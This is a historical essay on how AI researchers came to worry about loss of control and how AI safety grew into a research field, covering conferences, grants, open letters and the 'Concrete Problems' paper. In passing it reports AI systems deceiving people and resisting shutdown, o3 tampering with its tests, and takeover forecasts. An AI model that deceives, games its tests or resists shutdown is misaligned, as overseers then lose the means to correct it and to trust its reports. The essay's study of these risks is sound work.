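Shane Legg was already worried when he wrote his 2008 thesis, so he had no change of mind to explain. Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, conducted while Legg was a researcher, lists the safety of advanced AI among his interests, along with neural network design and biases in financial markets. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes his 2011 interview with the forum LessWrong as very candid about the risks.

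He told TIME that he would often bring up how soon AGI might arrive, and how dangerous it might be, to see whether people could think beyond the current state of the art. Many found the idea "completely bonkers". In the 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, a prediction he told TIME he had first made about a decade earlier.

Explanations that depend on deep learning therefore have trouble accounting for Legg, who held both the forecast and the worry before its breakthrough. His case also counts against the charge that people in AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share price. Russell has answered that charge by pointing out that some of them said it before they had a company, which fits Legg better than almost anyone. That doesn't settle whether Legg was right to set out to build AGI while thinking it was dangerous. He believed someone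 careful should be involved, but DeepMind's success then drew in competitors. He has kept to the same course, and in April 2025 he co-authored a long Google DeepMind paper on how to prevent severe harm from AGI, including harm from misaligned systems.

Eric Horvitz acted in the same months as Russell, but his documents show much less change of mind. Early in 2014 he proposed a hundred-year study of AI's effects on society to Stanford University, with a new report every five years. Stanford accepted in June. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the plan to the AAAI panel he had commissioned in 2008, not to any recent result or argument.

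Loss of control is one of eighteen topics he suggests. He asks whether it is possible, what might lead to it and what research could make it less likely. He writes, "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." Studies might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes can't happen, or might show how to prevent them. Elsewhere he worries that premature anxiety could slow or stop valuable research. He expects the harm from delays in using AI, for instance in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised.

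This is a small move from 2009, when the panel's interim report called the radical outcomes unlikely and advised members to say so. Horvitz now treated their likelihood as a question to investigate. He deserves some credit for consistency, because he wanted the question studied both when few of his colleagues cared about it and when many did. But a study can only be neutral if its sponsor is ready for a bad answer, and he thought much more about unwarranted fear than about unwarranted calm. His recent work deals with more immediate dangers. In October 2025, he and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that DNA suppliers' order-screening software would miss them, and they helped develop a patch.

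### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun kept working on neural networks when most of their colleagues had given up, and they later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The three still disagreed about the dangers of AI, so familiarity with the technology did not decide who would worry.

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, after ten years there, to talk freely about the risks. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports that he warned at the time that people would be in trouble if these systems became intent on gaining ever more control. That is a version of Omohundro's argument, which was already fifteen years old, but Hinton had changed his mind about the timing. He told The New York Times that May that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, and that he no longer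 thought so.

Russell's aliens gave the same notice, thirty to fifty years. Russell used that figure in 2013 to argue that people should already be in uproar, while Hinton, with much the same figure in mind, had felt no need to say anything. They differed about how much a distant danger should matter now.

Bengio says that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed his view of existential risk, according to the summary of an interview in The Diary Of CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025). He had known the argument for years. In his endorsement at the front of Russell's *Human Compatible*, he calls machines that do "what we ask but not what we really intend" a fundamental challenge for humanity. In January 2020 he told Quanta Magazine that Russell's ideas were "making their way into the minds of the AI community" and that researchers could put them into practice with deep learning. ChatGPT therefore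 made a research problem he already found interesting seem urgent.

By December 2025 Bengio was warning that transformative changes might be about two years away and that AI systems were already showing deception and resistance to shutdown. He had also founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own.

Hinton's mood seems to vary more. In December 2024 he put the risk of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. In early November 2026 he told The Guardian that a large incident, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems, could come that year or the next, but also that he was no "doomer" (Booth, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*). NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* quotes him as saying, "My gut is that we're still in control." Tom's Guide's *'We would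 have been better off never developing it'* reports that he wants an independent authority to approve AI models before release, as the American drugs regulator does with medicines.

A week later Hinton sounded more frightened. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes how, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he handed the microphone to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. Christiano said that if companies build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes, the chance that AI takes over is about even. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Hinton understood him to say it could happen within 18 months, found this terrifying and intended to tell a group of government leaders. In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss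 of control at 15 per cent over three years. Hinton was repeating a colleague's subjective estimate, but his fame will give it more weight than it would otherwise carry.

Later in the month, Hinton told Kennedy that companies were creating "alien beings" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). Russell had made the same comparison in his talk at Dulwich thirteen years earlier.

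### LeCun

LeCun watched the same progress from Facebook, later Meta, where he had run AI research since 2013. He was unworried both before and after language models improved. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines would not have it unless people built it in. Pinker holds the same view, which leaves Omohundro's argument unanswered.

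He thinks language models changed little, mainly because he doesn't believe they lead to human-level AI, so ChatGPT gave him no reason to expect it sooner. In his view, a machine has to learn how the physical world works and plan within it, and text alone can't teach it that. He acted on this at the end of 2025, when he left Meta to start a company that builds systems of this kind, called "world models".

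Russell said in 2024 that he agreed with LeCun that large language models might be "a detour on the route to AGI", but he was no less worried, so their disagreement cannot be only about language models. They differ about whether engineers will be able to give a very capable machine safe objectives, however it is built. LeCun expects engineers to manage it by trial and correction, as they have with other technologies.

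The six researchers' employers don't reliably predict who worries about AI either. LeCun worked for a company with a lot to gain from AI, which might explain his calm, but Legg works for another and is worried. Hinton quit his job before speaking out, so he at least thought his employer affected what he could say.

### 2013 and 2023

| Researcher | Earlier view | What changed it | Public statement |
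|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Worried by 2008 | No known change | Thesis, 2008; interview, 2011 |
| Horvitz | Doubtful, but wanted study | Little change | Panel report, 2009; Stanford plan, 2014 |
| Russell | Undecided since the 1990s | Better arguments and, probably, faster progress | Beijing panel, 2013 |
| Hinton | Thought the danger was decades away | Language models | Left Google, 2023 |
| Bengio | Took the problem seriously, without urgency | ChatGPT | 2023 |
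| LeCun | Unworried | No change | Critic before and after 2023 |

In 2013, Russell asked people to accept a chain of reasoning about machines that did not exist. Anyone who doubted one of the steps could go back to work untroubled. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio could point to a program that millions of people had tried. They added little to the argument and did not need to, because its assumption that very capable machines might arrive soon had become more believable.

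A slowdown in AI progress should also affect the two kinds of worry differently. If language models had stalled in 2024, Hinton and Bengio would have had good reason to worry less, because the models' progress had prompted their concern. Russell would have had less reason, since he had called for work to begin when he thought the machines were decades away. Progress continued, so this difference has not been tested.

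The public dates only roughly indicate when each researcher's beliefs changed. Hinton resigned in order to speak, so he must have been worried for some time before he said so publicly. Legg's stories about people who thought the subject was bonkers suggest that others may have kept similar worries to themselves. All six researchers are also famous, so this comparison would miss someone less well known who became worried in 2013 and calmed down by 2016 without telling a journalist about either change.

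People's later accounts of their reasons need even more care. In 2014 Russell gave GiveWell four reasons why his field had left the question alone. A year later he gave Quanta Magazine a reason that was not among those four, that it was "probably" just too far away. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview from November 2026, he said that computer scientists neglected ethics because they assumed that something on a screen could not physically hurt anyone. The interviewer asked whether he regretted not building safety into the foundations of his textbook by 2010, and he replied that he might have done it in 1994. These explanations could all be true, but he was answering a different question each time, and by 2026 he was talking about courts and power grids that run on software, which few people had in mind in 2013.

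Reporters alter testimony too, and quickly. Tom's Guide quotes Hinton as telling The Guardian that "it might be that we would have been better off" without AI. NDTV's version of the same interview drops the "might" and has him saying that humanity would have been better off. In August 2013, Bryson sensibly wrote up the Beijing panel within weeks, without waiting for the organisers to post the slides, because she was already starting to forget the details.

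## How the concern became a research subject, 2012 to 2017

In 2013 a computer scientist who shared Russell's worry could give talks about it but would have struggled to make a career of it. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) reports that fewer than five people were working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. Three years later the subject had university centres, workshops at the main machine learning conferences, and donors who funded dozens of projects.

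### Two new institutes

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who already funded older groups, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Like Bostrom's institute at Oxford, it studied threats to human survival in general. It had little money at first, and MIRI reports that CSER could begin hiring only after several large grants around 2015. It did have respectable advisers early on. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and two established AI academics, Margaret Boden and Murray Shanahan, among them.

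Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute in Boston in 2014. The other founders were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre; Meia Chita-Tegmark, who did research in developmental psychology; and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics. They ran it as volunteers. Krakovna's subject was the closest to AI, so the institute had no more standing among AI researchers than Yudkowsky's institute did. But its founders invited the leaders of the field to a meeting, and asked some of them to help organise it, rather than trying to win the argument themselves.

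### The conference in Puerto Rico

The meeting, titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The eleven-member organising committee included Russell, Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. The caption of a group photograph published by the Future of Life Institute names 79 people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, and two more members of the 2009 panel, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, but not Hinton, Bengio or LeCun.

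The 2009 panel had not included Bostrom or Yudkowsky. In Puerto Rico, Selman and Bostrom spoke in the same half-day session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Yudkowsky and Legg on its discussion panel. The other sessions dealt with jobs and the economy, how and when people might build human-level AI, and law and ethics. The organisers asked speakers on human-level AI to leave questions about what such machines would do, and whether they would have goals, for the later session on an intelligence explosion. This was sensible, because disagreements about dates often keep people from discussing the danger.

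The broad programme also made it easier for sceptics to come. Someone who thought superintelligence was nonsense could fly to Puerto Rico to talk about unemployment or the liability of carmakers. The organisers admitted no journalists and did not announce the conference until it was over, as *Slides online from the Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, notes. Nobody could publish another participant's remarks without permission. These rules removed most of the risk of attending for researchers who were afraid of looking unserious.

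The same rules mean there is little record of what the doubters said. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, recalled that he arrived expecting to answer objections and instead found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He wrote this the day before his institute began a fundraising drive, so he had a reason to describe the conference as a turning point. The participants agreed on something narrower in writing. They helped draft a list of research priorities, and many signed a letter recommending it.

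### A letter that almost anyone could sign

Russell drafted the letter and signed it first. When it came out on 11 January, just over 70 people had signed, and the total eventually reached 11,251. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the full text, which is four paragraphs long. The letter describes recent successes in AI, predicts a growing effect on society, and recommends more research to ensure that AI systems are "robust and beneficial". Its only hint of danger is the phrase "avoiding potential pitfalls", and the words "risk", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear.

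*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a longer document, accompanied the letter. It explains that "beneficial" means good for society and "robust" means that people can rely on getting those benefits, and it sums up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An engineer of driverless cars could take this to mean that the brakes should work in the rain, while Yudkowsky could take it to mean that a superintelligence should share human values. Both interpretations fit the wording, so the signatories ranged from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to their later critics LeCun and Etzioni.

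The priorities document does discuss loss of control, but only in its second half. The first half covers work that would be useful even if machines never matched people, such as forecasting which jobs will disappear and deciding who is liable for a driverless car's accidents. It divides the computer science into four topics:

- *Verification*: did I build the system right?
- *Validity*: did I build the right system?
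- *Security*: can outsiders manipulate it?
- *Control*: if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

An example from Russell and Norvig's textbook shows the difference between the first two. Engineers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The robot passes verification, because an engineer could prove that it meets its specification, but nobody wanted this behaviour. The engineers should have asked for a clean floor. This is Wiener's point about the purpose put into a machine.

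The second half of the document applies the same four headings to machines that might surpass people. Under verification, it considers a machine that rewrites itself and needs to check that the new version is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a formal system powerful enough for the task can't straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable. Under security, it suggests "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave if let out. Under control, it calls for *corrigible* systems, which do not try to avoid being switched off or given a new task.

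Russell and colleagues justify this second half by arguing that if the chance of success in the foreseeable future is more than negligible, a modest investment makes sense, just as home insurance makes sense although most houses never burn down. The comparison supports a small budget fairly well, but it does not help anyone decide how small, because insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody had such a figure for AI. Russell and colleagues also reject the charge that this research is "anti-AI", which suggests that they had already heard it.

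Signing such a letter is weak evidence of worry about superintelligence. In August 2015, GiveWell's staff were unsure whether the signatories believed that loss of control deserved research. GiveWell saw reason to take the danger more seriously if they did, but was also concerned that they might have signed without engaging with the question, because the people best placed to examine it would then be failing to do so.

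This argument deserves some suspicion because it reaches the same conclusion from either answer. It leaves out researchers who had thought about loss of control, judged it very unlikely or very distant, and signed because the rest of the agenda was worthwhile. LeCun was probably one of them. Conn (2015) reports in *The AI Wars* that LeCun said at a conference eleven months later that AI systems would lack the drives that make people harm each other.

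The letter mattered more for making research on superintelligence easier to justify than for what its signatories believed. In 2009 the field's leaders had advised members to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Now the president of the AAAI and research leaders at Facebook, Google and Microsoft had signed a letter whose attachment listed superintelligence as a legitimate topic, so a doctoral student who wanted to study it could show the letter to a doubtful supervisor.

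### Ten million dollars

Elon Musk, who had been in Puerto Rico, read the letter in the stronger sense. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, although the letter does not contain the phrase "AI safety". He promised $10 million for research. CSER (2015) announced the donation on 15 January, four days after the letter, and reported that most of the money would go to technical work.

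The Future of Life Institute then ran the grant competition that drew nearly 300 applications for almost $100 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced in July that 37 applicants would share about $7 million. The institute held back another $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising.

Only some of the projects concerned very capable machines. Three teams, including groups at Berkeley and Oxford, worked on systems that learn what people prefer by watching them. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon wanted AI systems to explain their decisions, Michael Webb at Stanford studied economic effects, and Heather Roff worked on human control of weapons. The largest sum, $1.5 million according to MIRI, went to Bostrom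 for a policy centre shared by Oxford and Cambridge.

Dietterich's project shows how a mainstream researcher could take part without changing his field. He wanted learning systems to notice situations their designers had not anticipated and to behave cautiously in them. He described this as the third stage in the history of AI. In the first, programs dealt with worlds such as chess, where everything is known. In the second, which began in the 1980s, researchers used probabilities for things that are uncertain but listed in advance. The third would deal with things that nobody had thought to list.

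Holden Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy had sent staff to Puerto Rico and followed the competition closely. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million and had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, so a one-year project would have left some of the later money impossible to spend. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which paid for more projects and made shorter ones possible.

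GiveWell was pleased with the result of this first large competition for research on safe AI, but listed several weaknesses. The institute had told finalists that they would have a better chance if they requested less than $100,000. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because such a small grant was not worth the paperwork. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the method that had made AI suddenly more capable.

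The funders and the applicants also knew each other well. Soares lived in a shared house with two GiveWell analysts, and one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Another adviser, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, sat on the review panel. Of the 11 proposals he supported, ten reached the second round and four won grants. GiveWell disclosed most of this itself, and with only a handful of full-time researchers in the field, it would have been hard to find informed reviewers who didn't know the applicants.

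Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had helped to run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy, thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Many of the three-year projects had budgets of about $60,000 a year, less than Dewey would have expected a single graduate student to cost.

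Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as safety research. The wording that had attracted so many signatures made this easy, since almost any improvement in reliability could count as "robust". Relabelled work can still be useful, as a method for explaining a program's decisions may be, whatever its inventor intended. But relabelling makes the number of safety projects a poor measure of how many people had turned to new problems.

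The letter also had a less visible effect that may have lasted longer. Partly because of it, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the academic computer science in the United States, contacted Russell, and he persuaded it to put language similar to the letter's into one of its calls for proposals. In early 2014 he had not expected government funders to pay for such work yet.

### Stanford and OpenAI

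Eric Horvitz set up a hundred-year study of the question at Stanford because he thought a university would be the most stable host. A standing committee appoints a new panel every five years, and the panel spends about a year on a public report. Stanford keeps an archive so that later readers can check old forecasts against events. The study does not employ researchers to solve the problems it describes.

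Its first report, in 2016, looked at life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Horvitz's panel had reached a similar conclusion in 2009, but the new report gave a date, so readers will soon be able to check it.

OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its backers included Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), and Ilya Sutskever left Google to join it. The founding statement gives two main reasons for its structure, that a company with no need to earn money for investors could concentrate on benefiting humanity, and that AI should be spread widely instead of belonging to a few. Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) reports that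 the founders also thought it hard to predict how much AI could "damage society if built or used incorrectly", which covers both misspecified objectives and misuse.

Spreading AI widely is a reasonable response to the fear that one company will dominate, but it does not fix a misspecified objective, because a dangerous machine is no safer when a thousand laboratories have it instead of one. OpenAI's founders seem to have seen this difficulty. In their press release, which Conn (2015) reproduced the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) ends the sentence at "as possible", without "safely".

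The other reason did not last long. In 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn a limited return. OpenAI, which concern about powerful AI had helped create, is now one of the companies competing hardest to build it.

OpenAI's $1 billion does not belong among the year's achievements for safety research, though Conn counts it there in *The AI Wars*, written for the Future of Life Institute, along with $15 million for a new centre at Cambridge. The $1 billion was a promise, OpenAI expected to spend "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, and most of the work was to make AI more capable. Conn expected OpenAI's researchers to address safety problems "as they come up", but Russell had argued the opposite, that the work should start early.

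### Workshops and a centre at Berkeley

Computer scientists build careers largely on conference papers, so work on the subject had to be presented at conferences. MIRI reports that the AAAI held its first workshop on safety and ethics in 2015. In December of that year NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, included a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of Baidu, told the audience that he was glad other people were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it. Legg thought the subject was "both overblown and underemphasized", and argued that early research would give later researchers a framework.

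The following summer Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, used money from the 2015 grants to run a workshop on reliable machine learning at ICML, another leading conference. His career suggests that the subject had become a profession. He had signed the 2015 letter as a student, and he continued to work on these problems after becoming a professor at Berkeley.

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, an amount equal to most of what the 37 teams had shared a year earlier. The centre pursued his idea of machines that learn what people want and remain uncertain about it. In 2015 he had told Quanta Magazine that he wanted AI that is "provably aligned" with human values, and admitted that he chose the phrase to provoke, because proof and human values seem incompatible.

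He used DeepMind's Atari program to explain what such a proof would involve. It would be relatively easy to prove that the program can never change its goal of raising the score, since it can only make moves inside the game. If it had a robot arm, it could reach into the console and alter the score display, so the proof would also have to cover the console. Engineers can sometimes write proofs about physical systems by making cautious assumptions about the world. For example, a proof that no two aircraft will collide can assume only that they accelerate within certain limits, and it then holds for every flight within those limits.

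Nobody has a comparable description of what people value. Russell acknowledged in his priorities document that engineers can't prove a specification correct, because "beneficial" has no formal definition. He was more confident that someone would pay for the research, since a company would quickly lose its customers if its domestic robot cooked the family cat when the fridge was empty.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

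In June 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Three worked at Google, one at OpenAI, one was at Stanford and one at Berkeley. In 2015 Steinhardt and Amodei had given GiveWell a list of promising research areas, including better ways for machines to learn goals and to cope with unfamiliar conditions. The paper turned such areas into problems that machine learning researchers could start on immediately.

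It deals with accidents, which it defines as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. It does not rely on superintelligence, and its authors thought that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion vague. Their main example is an office cleaning robot, which can go wrong in five ways:

- *Side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
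- *Reward hacking*: the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or stops looking.
- *Scalable oversight*: the owner can't check every decision, so the robot must learn from a few answers that it may throw away sweet wrappers but not phones.
- *Safe exploration*: the robot should try new ways of mopping, but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

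The first two problems arise because the designers chose the wrong objective. In the third, they know the right one, but checking it often enough is impractical. The last two can occur even with a good objective, while the machine is learning or after its surroundings change. For each problem the paper suggests possible solutions and experiments.

One suggestion for reducing side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. Suppose it earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The direct route takes three seconds and breaks a vase, for a score of 7. Going round the vase takes five seconds, for a score of 5, so the robot breaks the vase. The designers could then subtract *p* points for every object the robot changes, counting the box and the vase as one object each.

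| Action | Score | With *p* = 1 | With *p* = 4 | With *p* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 7 − 2*p* | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Going round | 5 − *p* | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 the robot still breaks the vase, and with a penalty of 6 it doesn't move at all. It does what its owner wants only if the penalty *p* is between 2 and 5. The method is attractive because the designers never had to mention vases, and they can't list everything that people care about. But they still have to find the right penalty and decide what counts as a change.

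They must also decide what to compare the room with. If the robot loses points for any difference from how the room looked at the start, it has a reason to stop a person from moving the vase. The paper therefore considers comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. A student can test each version in a simple simulated room, count the broken vases and publish the result, which makes this the kind of problem that Russell had found missing in 2014.

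The added precision had drawbacks. The five problems do not include resistance to being switched off, which was central to Omohundro's argument. A penalty that protects vases in a simulated room might also fail with a machine clever enough to find changes that its designers forgot to measure. Still, some of the problems turned out to be real. In 2025, for example, METR used the term "reward hacking" for o3's tampering with its tests.

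Burden describes a general shift after 2014 from theory to experiments and attributes it partly to deep learning, which gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like. "Concrete Problems" was part of that shift. Unlike MIRI's mathematical work, it proposed that machine learning researchers use the methods they already had.

### Back to Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. CSER (2017) calls it a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference. The participants adopted 23 principles, each of which needed at least 90 per cent support. Thousands of other people later signed them.

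Most of the principles, such as those on shared benefits, privacy, and cooperation between researchers and governments, would have fitted easily into the 2015 letter. But some use the kind of language that the organisers had kept out of the text people signed that year. One is that people should plan for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and another is that systems that improve themselves should be under strict controls.

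Part of the old method remained. Under the principle on existential risk, efforts to address these risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", so a sceptic who expects no impact can agree and do nothing. The principle on future capabilities is to avoid strong assumptions about their upper limits, because there is no consensus. That would have ruled out the 2009 panel's advice to reassure the public, and would also rule out telling the public that superintelligence is certain.

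### How large the field became

Any count of the field depends on whom it includes. MIRI's figure of fewer than five in 2014 covered only people who worked full-time on aligning machines smarter than humans. It left out Russell, who also taught and did other research, and roboticists who worked on ordinary safety. MIRI was also about to ask for donations, which would look more important if the field were tiny. But even a count several times larger would have been very small compared with the thousands of people who attended a single machine learning conference.

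Stephen McAleese's "AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025" gives a later figure using a broader definition. He listed organisations that work on AI safety, including teams inside companies, and estimated how many full-time staff each had. His total for 2025 was about 1,100 people, of whom about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy and other matters. His estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 in technical research, so more than half of the growth was in non-technical work. Some of the growth may come from a more complete list, and counting by organisation can easily miss professors who work on the subject in ordinary departments.

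The field looks much larger when measured by all published papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, and the yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period. Its definition includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explanations of how programs reach decisions, so many of the researchers would say they work on AI ethics or simply on machine learning. Even with this broad definition, safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. The count of 43 papers from the first grants is far narrower because it includes only work funded by one competition.

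Spending on safety is the hardest measure to compare, because companies rarely publish it. Comparing one donor's budgets over time at least keeps the definition of safety spending fairly steady. In 2015 Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million to a competition that awarded about $7 million for up to three years of work. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million within five months.

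## How many AI researchers share the concern, and why others do not

The 1,100 or so people who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025 were a tiny share of AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports 165,226 different authors on papers posted to a preprint server in four branches of computer science between January 2020 and February 2024. That is about 150 for every safety researcher. Some of these people share the concern without working on it, some have considered and rejected it, and many have barely thought about it.

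### The reasons for not worrying

Andrew Ng, Baidu's former chief scientist, gave the best-known reason for not sharing the concern. He compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which may one day be a real problem but is not one that anybody can usefully work on yet. Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Overcrowding would take generations to develop, but the first settlers would need air on the first day. Ng's comparison therefore works only if people will have time to fix a very capable machine after they switch it on, and the two sides disagree about whether they will.

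The claim that AGI is far away has become harder to defend. Since 2016 AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median year by which researchers thought this had an even chance of happening was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined less strictly. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the results, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. Just over half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, which means many of them expected one soon.

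Other researchers object that the worry distracts from present harms. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that vague talk of extinction serves as "a smokescreen" for duller and much more urgent problems. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) uses the historian David C. Brock's term for such fears, "wishful worries", which he defines as "problems that it would be nice to have".

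This objection depends on whether one worry crowds out another. O'Donovan's team asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them. Those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of those who did not), but they were also more likely to name privacy (5 per cent against 2 per cent). This belief does not seem to make researchers indifferent to present-day problems. But money and legislators' time are limited in a way that an individual's worries are not, and a survey of researchers can't show how a parliament divides its attention.

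Critics also suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies. It makes their products sound impressive to investors, and it could lead to strict rules that a company with many lawyers can handle more easily than a start-up can. Schneier on Security adds that many of the people who voice these fears are still building the technology as fast as they can.

The worry is older than the companies, as Legg's case shows, but a company can still profit from it. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, found that about the same share of researchers in industry and academia named existential risk, and that those in industry were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI. If self-interest were the main explanation for the worry, one would expect industry researchers to express it more often. This evidence is about ordinary employees, however, and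 an executive who mentions extinction while raising money may still be acting from self-interest.

### How colleagues received the subject

Another reason for dismissing the concern was that its advocates were outsiders. David Krueger was an insider who shared it. He joined the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013, when it was one of the few places that specialised in deep learning. In his 2026 memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls wondering whether the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or simply hadn't thought about it. He found that, with a few alarming exceptions, they hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

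Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the subject harder to avoid. Krueger remembers virtually all AI researchers being annoyed by the press coverage, and thinks they engaged with the argument only because they felt they had to defend their field in public. Bengio, one of his supervisors, played down the danger on the radio and sent the group an article criticising the 2015 open letter. Krueger disagreed by email, and 66 replies followed, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's. In his first message he wrote that the research priorities attached to the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, "to gain wider support".

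AI researchers could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, but Krueger says they dismissed him too, as a specialist in methods that deep learning had overtaken. By that standard, only deep learning researchers were qualified to warn about the risks of AI, and in 2014 very few of them had considered those risks.

By about 2016, people were mostly polite about the concern rather than mocking. When a stranger at a conference asked Krueger what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. The stranger would reply that this was cool, and that they worked on computer vision. If Krueger asked whether they were worried too, they usually said "not really". He felt that people treated him like a cult member and wanted to change the subject.

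Krueger now runs a non-profit that campaigns on these risks, and his memory is not perfect. In his diary, he writes that Russell started to speak out around the time of Bostrom's book or up to a year later, but the Beijing panel took place eleven months before the book. Still, he reprints his email from the time, and his impression that colleagues had not considered the question matches what Karnofsky concluded as an outsider.

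### A sociological critique

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied why the people who do worry hold their beliefs. According to a summary of their study by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, AI safety has its own "epistemic culture", meaning its own habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined four activities that sustain this culture: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that its members' moral convictions have fused with their factual claims.

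To illustrate this, they imagine a computer science student who joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*. She chooses a career to reduce the risks from AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. Later she realises how strongly one community has shaped her decisions. Even if nobody deceives her, she rarely has to defend the basic premise, because most of the people whose opinion she values accepted it before she met them.

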